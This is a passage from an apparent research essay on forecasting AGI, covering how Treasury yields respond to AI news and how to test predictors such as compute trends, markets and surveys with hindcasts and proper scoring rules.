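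This explanation holds only if something stops wealthy investors from borrowing at almost no interest to buy shares, which would push the safe rate back up. In the 2026 model, shares are expected to return over 20 percentage points more than safe assets, compared with 6 points before. Investors would ignore such a large gap only if they couldn't borrow enough or thought shares were extremely risky. The model shows that low rates and rapid growth can coexist, but not that this is happening in the Treasury market, where pension funds, foreign governments and wealthy investors hold much of the debt.

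Maresca says the two models "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities" and doesn't think the second refutes the first, according to Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*. That range runs from about zero to 16%, so a forecaster can't tell from the theory alone what AGI would do to interest rates.

### A glut of savings

The rich could also push rates down, because they tend to save a larger share of their income. In the January version of his model in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, Caballero (2026) argues that AI's gains go mostly to owners of capital, whose saving rate rises as they get wealthier. The extra saving lowers the return investors require, which supports high share prices and more investment in AI. Unlike Maresca's second model, this one doesn't depend on anyone expecting a lower income.

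His July revision gives a formula for the interest rate once the economy has settled:

R = ρ/(1 + kW)

Here ρ measures impatience, W is the wealth of capital owners, and k is how much they value wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 4% and kW rises from 1 to 3, the rate falls from 2% to 1%.

The revision explains the bond data less well. Caballero now finds that interest rates rise during the investment boom, because companies need so much money to build, and fall only after the economy has accumulated a large stock of AI capital. If so, good AI news should raise short-term yields and perhaps lower long-term ones. But Andrews and Farboodi found that around the releases that brought AGI forecasts forward, real yields fell most at short maturities. Share prices also did not clearly rise, which is another problem for an explanation based on growing wealth, although they vary so much that a small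 rise would be easy to miss.

### Safer government debt

Yields can also fall when investors become more confident that the government can pay its debts. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, points out that Treasury bonds lose value after bad news about the government's finances, so they aren't as safe as the simple theory assumes. AI could instead bring good news about those finances, which could lower yields.

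*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) develops this argument, starting from rules of thumb published by the Congressional Budget Office. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower each year for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue, but its mandatory spending falls by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the reverse effect and leaves more money to pay bondholders, because tax receipts rise with incomes while much of the spending depends on how many people are old or on what Congress decides.

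They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly growth would make the government's debt worth $1.3 trillion more. This allows for the higher interest rates that faster growth would normally bring; without them, the gain would be $2.5 trillion. The debt's market value is about $32 trillion, so its price would rise by about 4%. The post gives two figures for the resulting fall in yields, 0.70 and 1.01 percentage points. The smaller figure is about right if the debt's average duration is six years, since 4/6 ≈ 0.7.

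This explanation requires much smaller changes in belief. Around the 17 releases in an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, the 10-year yield fell by 0.09 points over 15 days. If 0.1 points of growth lowers yields by 0.70 points, each release had to raise expected growth by only

0.1 × 0.09/0.70 ≈ 0.013 points

or about 0.2 points for all 17. That is far more plausible than a 1.47-point fall in expected growth.

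Evidence from other markets gives less support to the idea that Treasury yields fell because government debt became safer. Insurance against a US government default should get cheaper if Treasury bonds become safer, but Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent change in the price of five-year contracts. Yields on high-quality corporate bonds fell along with Treasury yields, and the gap between them did not widen after good AI news, as it might have if only government debt had become safer. This isn't conclusive, because AI could make companies safer too. Safer government debt also has trouble explaining Björkegren's result, because open models should increase tax revenue as well.

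The argument is weakest for AGI. The budget office's rules describe ordinary productivity growth, in which wages rise and the government taxes them. If AGI replaced most workers, wage-tax revenue could collapse just as more people needed support, unless Congress taxed the owners of AI instead. Kung, Lustig and Paron also warn that Congress might use the extra revenue for tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s. Bond investors could therefore welcome moderately useful AI and still have reason to fear AGI.

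### What a change in yields can reveal

Yields may well respond to AI news, but they don't show when investors expect AGI. Under Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, a 0.09-percentage-point fall in yields means that investors expect about 0.045 points less growth each year. According to Kung, Lustig and Paron, the same fall could mean that they expect 0.013 points more growth. A forecaster who doesn't know which explanation is right can't tell whether lower yields mean that investors think AGI is closer or further away.

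AI can also push yields up and down at the same time. The asset manager PIMCO studied a real forward rate, the market's inflation-adjusted rate for a five-year loan starting in five years. On 43 days when labs released major models, the rate fell by about one percentage point in total. Over the whole period since January 2023 it rose by about one point, so it must have risen by about two points on all the other days combined. PIMCO attributes the falls to workers saving more because they fear for their jobs, and to better expectations for government finances.

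Borrowing to build data centers probably caused some of the rise. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, expect the need for this borrowing to be large and persistent. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) links the borrowing to the jump in 30-year yields in May 2026, when they reached their highest level since 2007. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) suggests the effect is limited, because AI companies' bonds are becoming less like Treasury bonds and so compete with them less directly.

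If these rival explanations are right that automation can make people save more, low yields are poor evidence for Chow and colleagues' conclusion that investors don't expect rapid growth. Low yields are still reasonable evidence for their other conclusion, that investors don't expect extinction soon, because both workers and shareholders would have less reason to save for a future they didn't expect to see.

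Other data could help separate the explanations.

| Explanation for lower yields | Data to collect around releases | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Investors expect slower growth | Professional forecasts of long-run growth | Forecasts fall after strong releases |
| Workers save because they fear automation | Saving by households that own no shares | Saving rises most in occupations exposed to AI |
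| The rich save more as AI makes them wealthier | Wealth and bond purchases of the richest households | Both rise after strong releases |
| Government debt becomes safer | Interest-rate swaps and bonds of governments with little debt | Treasury yields fall by more than these other rates |

Household data will be the hardest to use. The four labs released major models on 16 dates in 2025, or about once every 16 trading days, so a quarterly survey would mix the effects of several releases. The government-debt explanation is the easiest to test, because interest-rate swaps, in which two parties exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones, trade every day and don't depend on the US government repaying its debt. If swap rates fall as much as Treasury yields around new releases, safer government debt can't be the main reason yields fell.

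## How to test which predictors work

Forecasters can test how well each kind of evidence predicts milestones that come before AGI, such as a benchmark score or the length of task an AI can complete. They can't check AGI forecasts against past arrivals, because AGI will arrive only once, and the forecasts will be of little use afterward. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

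Testing predictors on earlier milestones assumes that whatever predicts those milestones also predicts AGI, which could be wrong. Compute might predict test scores well until 2030 and then fail because the last few human skills depend on something else. Bond yields might correctly indicate that growth of 30% a year isn't coming soon, even if they are useless for predicting next year's test scores. Chow and colleagues never claimed that yields track small advances. Early milestones are therefore a fairer test of compute trends and time horizons than of bond yields.

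### What a valid test needs

The event being forecast needs a date and someone to judge whether it happened. "AI will transform office work" is too vague to score. A version that can be scored is "an AI agent will succeed on 80% of the Remote Labor Index by the end of 2027." The drawback of this precision is that, as *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out, forecasting tournament questions are much tidier than the situations people actually face.

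A hindcast tests a forecasting method by applying it only to data available at a past date, then comparing the forecast with what happened next. Later information can easily leak in. For example, a hindcast from the end of 2025 can't use the American government's later, much lower count of jobs added that year. The choice of method can leak information too. People now study training compute partly because it has worked, and a tester in 2012 might have picked a different predictor.

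A good method should also beat a simple trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, hindcast the costs of 53 technologies and worked out how large a trend's errors should be. In the simplest version of their model,

expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Here the error is in the logarithm of cost, K is the typical size of random yearly changes in that logarithm, τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks, and m is how many past yearly changes the forecaster used to estimate the trend. The τ term comes from future shocks, which add up. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend, which matters more the further the trend is extended. With K at 0.2 and five past changes, a rival method has to beat a typical error of about 25% one year ahead and a factor of three ten years ahead.

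Finally, the test needs a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. The best known is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. To see why the rule is proper, suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports p. The expected score is

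q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. Without the squares, someone who believed 70% would do best by reporting 100%.

The logarithmic score, −ln(probability given to what happened), is also proper but penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance has a Brier score of 0.98, barely worse than the 0.90 for someone who gave it 5%. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 3.0. Either rule can score a timeline if forecasters give the probability that a milestone will have arrived by the end of each year.

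### A worked example

Suppose two methods forecast four milestones. One gives each milestone a 25% chance, the other gives each 5%, and all four happen.

| Forecast for each milestone | Brier score | Average logarithmic score | Chance of all four if independent | Chance of all four if one cause drives them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.56 | 1.39 | 0.39% | 25% |
| 5% | 0.90 | 3.00 | 0.0006% | 5% |

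Both methods did worse than someone who always answered 50%, but the 25% method did better than the other on both scores. How strongly the evidence favors the 25% method depends on whether the milestones are independent. If they are, the ratio is 5⁴, or 625 to 1. If a single cause drives all four, so that they nearly always happen together or not at all, it is little more than 5 to 1. If two separate causes each drive two milestones, it is about 25 to 1.

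Whether the milestones were independent or shared a cause can determine which method a reader should believe. A reader who started out 10 to 1 in favor of the 5% method should end up more than 60 to 1 against it if the milestones were independent, but still 2 to 1 in favor of it if they had one cause. The scores are identical in both cases, so a table of scores can't show which method to believe. AI milestones often share a cause. For instance, reasoning models raised results in mathematics, programming and science at about the same time.

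### Hindcasting the costs of 62 technologies

The most thorough comparison of rival predictors comes from outside AI. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested six formulas, of which two matter most here:

Moore: cost = A × exp(−mt)

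Wright: cost = B × x⁻ʷ

In the Moore formula, cost falls at a steady rate m over time t, regardless of what anyone does. In the Wright formula, named after an engineer who studied aircraft production in 1936, cost falls as manufacturers gain experience, measured by cumulative production x. For each past year, the researchers fitted every formula to the earlier data and compared its forecasts with later costs.

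Wright's formula was the most accurate, but Moore's was close behind. One formula that combined time and production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. The technology being forecast affected accuracy about ten times as much as the formula did. Errors also grew quickly as forecasts looked further ahead. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to project that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (expected range 3 to 12) and 2 cents in 2030 (expected range 0.4 to 11).

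The two formulas did about equally well because production usually grew exponentially. If x = exp(gt), Wright's formula becomes

cost = B × exp(−wgt)

which is Moore's formula with m = wg. Suppose cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts cost by 20%. An observer can describe this as learning from experience or as a fall of about 7% a year, and the forecasts will be the same. They separate only when production growth changes. If doubling started to take six years, Wright's formula would predict a 20% fall over those six years and Moore's would predict 36%.

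Compute is also hard to test as a predictor of AI progress. As long as training compute grows about fivefold a year, a forecast based on compute and one based on the calendar will agree, and both will look accurate. They would disagree if spending slowed, which is when a planner would most need to know which to trust.

Wright's formula had an advantage in these tests because the researchers used the actual level of future production as its input. A real forecaster would have to predict production too. Compute forecasts often have the same advantage when people check them afterward using the amount of compute companies actually bought.

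### Experts and superforecasters on AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 domain experts and superforecasters in 2022, and 38 of its 172 questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

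| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

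Scored as four yes-or-no questions, these forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios favors the experts by about 65 to 1. If faster progress in language models caused all four outcomes, the evidence favors the experts by only somewhere between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

Other results from the tournament suggest that the experts may not have understood AI especially well. They also expected more progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, and their forecasts there were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Experts may simply be optimistic about technology, which improves their accuracy when a field speeds up but reduces it otherwise. Across all resolved questions, the two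 groups were about equally accurate.

The tournament mostly tested groups of people, whose forecasts mixed many kinds of evidence. The organizers also tested one predictor directly by scoring a computer rule that extended the current trend. Neither individual forecasters nor the median of the whole group beat this rule, although the median was much more accurate than a typical member. Many questions were about quantities that change slowly, which suits a rule like this, so its success may not carry over to AI.

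Short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with what participants believed about long-run risks, so a reader couldn't have used the early results to decide whose view of 2100 to adopt. A more relevant question, which resolves in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists by then. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

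Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review covers newer forecasts, including his own entries in the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the most pessimistic, followed by AI experts. Interpreting company leaders' six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have produced good forecasts.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, above most) | 94% by September 2026 |
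| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves an unsolved problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

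Todd had given the last of these a 7% chance by the end of 2027. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Like the tournament, the review compares groups of people, but Todd's explanation for the misses points to a predictor. In early 2025 nobody knew whether AI would keep to the faster pace that began in 2024 or return to the older one, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between. The faster trend proved right. This one choice of trend could explain most of the misses in the table, so they provide much less evidence than five independent failures would. Todd also checked whether five personal forecasts had stayed within their stated ranges. Three had, and the other two were much too slow.

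Forecasts made one year ahead have done better. In a survey that Epoch AI scored, the median entrant expected a FrontierMath score of 40% at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecast was too low for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use (60% against a result of 72.6%), and for the cybersecurity test Cybench (62% against 82%). It was too high for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test (88% against 81%). The entrants had chosen to take part in a survey about AI. In August 2025, with more information, Todd expected a FrontierMath score of only 32% at the end of 2026, and most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected less. Forecasts for the same test can therefore depend a great deal on whom a survey asks.

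People are also too sure of their answers. *Forecasting AI 2025 Update* (Carlini, 2025) asked readers for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the result. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no result could have fallen within more than half of them. Respondents were overconfident on every other question too.

How accurate a forecast looks can depend on when it is checked. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers and judged the forecasts about right overall. After the advances of 2025 and 2026, most people would say the researchers had expected slower progress than occurred. Those who score forecasts should therefore set the date of the check before they know the result.

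### The record of AI 2027 and biological anchors

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, graded it by comparing actual progress with the predicted pace. If AI takes nine months to reach a level that the scenario has it reaching in six, the pace is about 67%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) puts overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. Compute growth was mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the largest training run. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a forecast of $18 billion. But the best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the forecast of 85%, and OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June.

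By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had raised the estimate to 70–90%. Revenue was by then far ahead of the scenario, which, according to Todd, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The political predictions did worse. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described, and the scenario's largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would think about AI.

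The grade depends heavily on choices made afterward. Time horizons grew at 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on whether the prediction comes from a central run of the authors' model or from the curve they originally published, which contained an error. In August, AI's effect on the speed of research was the measure furthest behind the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR's estimate for Anthropic was right, this effect was five months ahead. AI research had probably sped up, but so large a change in under three months also shows how poorly anyone can measure this effect, on which the scenario depends.

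This exercise tests a scenario that combined compute, time horizons and its authors' judgment, so it can't show which of these accounts for its accuracy. Nobody has published how a plain trend would have scored on the same questions. The part that most distinguishes *AI 2027* from a plain trend, AI rapidly taking over AI research, is set in 2027 and has hardly been tested.

An earlier forecast by Kokotajlo, the 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, has a similar record. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that its technical predictions held up, while its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to develop into agents, and predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use around 5×10²⁵ FLOP. Nardo argues that such a record is becoming less useful because politics and the economy will increasingly decide what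 happens with AI. This warning is reasonable, but it rests largely on one forecaster's record.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra's 2020 model with predicting that scaling would work, but considers the model's dates in the 2050s no longer plausible. The judgment about dates compares the model with current opinion, since nobody can score a median of 2050 in 2026, but some parts of the model can be checked now.

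Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, which at the projected price would buy 4×10²⁶ FLOP. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 5×10²⁶ for Grok 4, released that year. Cotra's forecast for algorithms was much further off. It assumed a tenfold gain per decade, or a factor of about 3 in five years. The middle of the range of later estimates is a threefold gain every year, which is a factor of 243 over the same period.

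The third part, how much compute a transformative AI requires, can't be tested until one exists. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* reports that Kokotajlo also treated this part separately, praising the model but replacing its biological estimates with his own. The record of biological anchors therefore supports extrapolating compute and counts against the original estimate of algorithmic progress, but it provides little evidence about whether the brain was a sensible reference.

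Cotra has also made a forecast that is easier to score. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it being between about 15 and 40. In March, after a new model reached an estimated 12 hours, she called her forecasts much too conservative. METR's November figure was up to 27 hours, which is within her range, although METR had changed its tasks by then. Her January forecast may well turn out to be more accurate than she thought in March.

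### When every series rises together

Training compute, AI revenue, capital spending and test scores have all risen for years, so any two of them will be strongly correlated. This correlation shows only that both rose. Each will also be correlated with the American national debt, for example, because the debt has grown too.

Economists usually guard against spurious relationships by comparing changes instead of levels. If compute drives progress, AI should improve more after years in which compute grew more. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues took this approach with 51 products and technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). When they compared levels of cost and production instead, a standard check indicated a possibly spurious relationship in about half the cases. They also found that when production grows smoothly, its effect on cost is hard to measure,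 because there are few years of unusually fast or slow growth.

AI has the same difficulty and a short record to test against, since the fast growth in language models' training compute since 2020 provides only about six yearly changes. The clearest change of pace so far came in April 2024, when the leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising almost twice as fast, although training compute did not speed up to match. Comparing levels would miss this because both kept rising.

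Comparing several AI fields over the same period gives more data. Suppose that over one year compute for programming grows tenfold and ability rises 20 points on some common scale, while compute for robotics doubles and ability rises 14 points. If the gain is a constant plus some number of points per tenfold increase in compute, programming gives

constant + effect = 20

and robotics, since a doubling is 0.30 of a tenfold increase, gives

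constant + 0.30 × effect = 14

The effect of compute is then about 8.6 points, and the other 11.4 would have come anyway. A forecaster who looked only at programming might have credited compute with all 20. A real comparison would need many fields and a scale that means the same thing in each. It would also have to account for companies putting the most compute into the fields where they already expect progress.

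Sudden shocks help because they change one factor for reasons that have little to do with the others. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) used the Second World War to separate the Moore and Wright explanations in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*. The American military ordered huge numbers of aircraft and weapons because it was at war, not because they had become cheaper. They found that production experience and technical progress that would have happened anyway contributed about equally to falling costs.

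Export controls on chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. If compute were all that mattered, Chinese models should fall further behind as the controls take effect. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues still considered 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of computing power, and found that the best Chinese models were only about four months behind on Epoch AI's index. They suspect that the index understates the gap. Smuggled chips and techniques copied from American companies also weaken the test, because they let Chinese developers benefit from compute the controls were meant to deny them.

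Model releases are another kind of shock, and there have been enough of them to study bond yields around many dates. But economists can explain either a rise or a fall in yields as a sign that AGI is closer, so a test of yields is weak evidence unless researchers predict the direction beforehand.

Forecasters can also make conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. Sarma and colleagues recommend them because a decision-maker wants to know how a choice would change the outcome. A forecaster might give a milestone a 50% chance if AI spending keeps growing and 20% if it falls by a third. If spending keeps growing, only the 50% forecast can be scored, so testing both forecasts requires many cases, including some where spending grows and some where it falls. The difference between the two probabilities also doesn't show the effect of a spending cut, because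 investors may cut spending after AI disappoints them.

AI systems could make such forecasts cheaply. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that these systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges.

### A test that could start now

A test of AGI predictors could begin with forecasts registered by December 31, 2026. It would check whether each predictor improves on a simple trend.

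| Predictor | Data available to forecasters |
|---|---|
| Trend (baseline) | Past values of the milestone itself |
| Compute | Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and AI chip sales |
| Markets | 10- and 30-year real Treasury yields; share prices of AI companies and chipmakers |
| Economy | AI developers' revenue; capital spending by data-center companies |
| Politics | Data-center moratoriums; bills to ban or pause AI; changes in export controls |
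| Surveys | Latest answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and Metaculus |

The organizers would randomly assign several teams to each predictor, to separate the value of the data from the skill of the forecasters. All teams would get the compute trend, and each would also get data on its assigned predictor. AI forecasters could serve as extra teams, although what a model has learned about compute in training can't be removed. Every team would submit a probability for each milestone and a written rule for deriving it from the data.

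The first round could include these milestones, all with a deadline of December 31, 2027.

| Field | Milestone | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A public model has a 50% time horizon of at least 167 hours | METR |
| Freelance work | An AI agent succeeds on at least 80% of the Remote Labor Index | The index's creators |
| General ability | A model scores at least 180 on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI |
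| Robotics | A robot makes coffee in nine out of ten homes it has never entered | Independent panel |
| Employment | Call-center employment worldwide is at least 15% below its 2023 peak | Revelio Labs |
| Productivity | American output per hour grows at least 3.5% over four quarters | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

The organizers should adjust the thresholds so that, based on the trend, most have a 20% to 80% chance of being reached, since we learn little from near-certain outcomes. The index stood at 161 in August and was rising about 15 points a year, so 180 has a roughly even chance. None of the milestones is a predictor, because a question about revenue, for example, would favor the teams that had revenue data.

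The organizers would score teams on what happens, even if a government bans large training runs. Otherwise the political data could never prove useful, and a team whose forecast failed could blame interference. A group that forecasts only uninterrupted progress, as the AI Futures Project does, would have to add its probability of an interruption. The organizers would average the logarithmic scores of the teams using each predictor and compare each average with the baseline. They would also publish Brier scores.

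The number of outcomes required depends on how much the forecasts differ. Suppose one predictor leads to forecasts of 60%, the trend gives 40%, and 60% is correct. Each outcome then adds an average of

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.081

to the logarithm of the odds in the predictor's favor. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 requires a total of ln(20), or 3.0, which takes 37 independent outcomes on average. To have an 80% chance of reaching those odds, the test needs about 70.

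| Correct forecast | Rival forecast | Independent outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 7 |
| 70% | 30% | 16 |
| 60% | 40% | About 70 |
| 55% | 45% | About 290 |

Testing five predictors makes it more likely that one will look good by luck. Requiring odds of 100 to 1 would compensate for this and raise the 70 to about 100.

Those outcomes have to be independent, which AI milestones are not. If the organizers asked 24 questions a year, four in each field, and the correlation between any two outcomes averaged 0.1, a year's questions would be worth

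24 / (1 + 23 × 0.1) ≈ 7

independent outcomes. The full test would then take about 14 years, even if surprises in one year were unrelated to those in the next. More questions of the same kind would hardly help, because at that correlation no number of them is worth more than ten independent outcomes. Two rounds, ending in December 2028, would be worth about 15, nearly enough to tell a method that correctly says 70% from one that says 30%.

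Testing predictors on data from earlier years (hindcasting) could give results sooner, but those results deserve less weight because the people designing the tests know how AI has developed since. If AGI arrives before 2029, forecasters will have had time to identify only the worst predictors.
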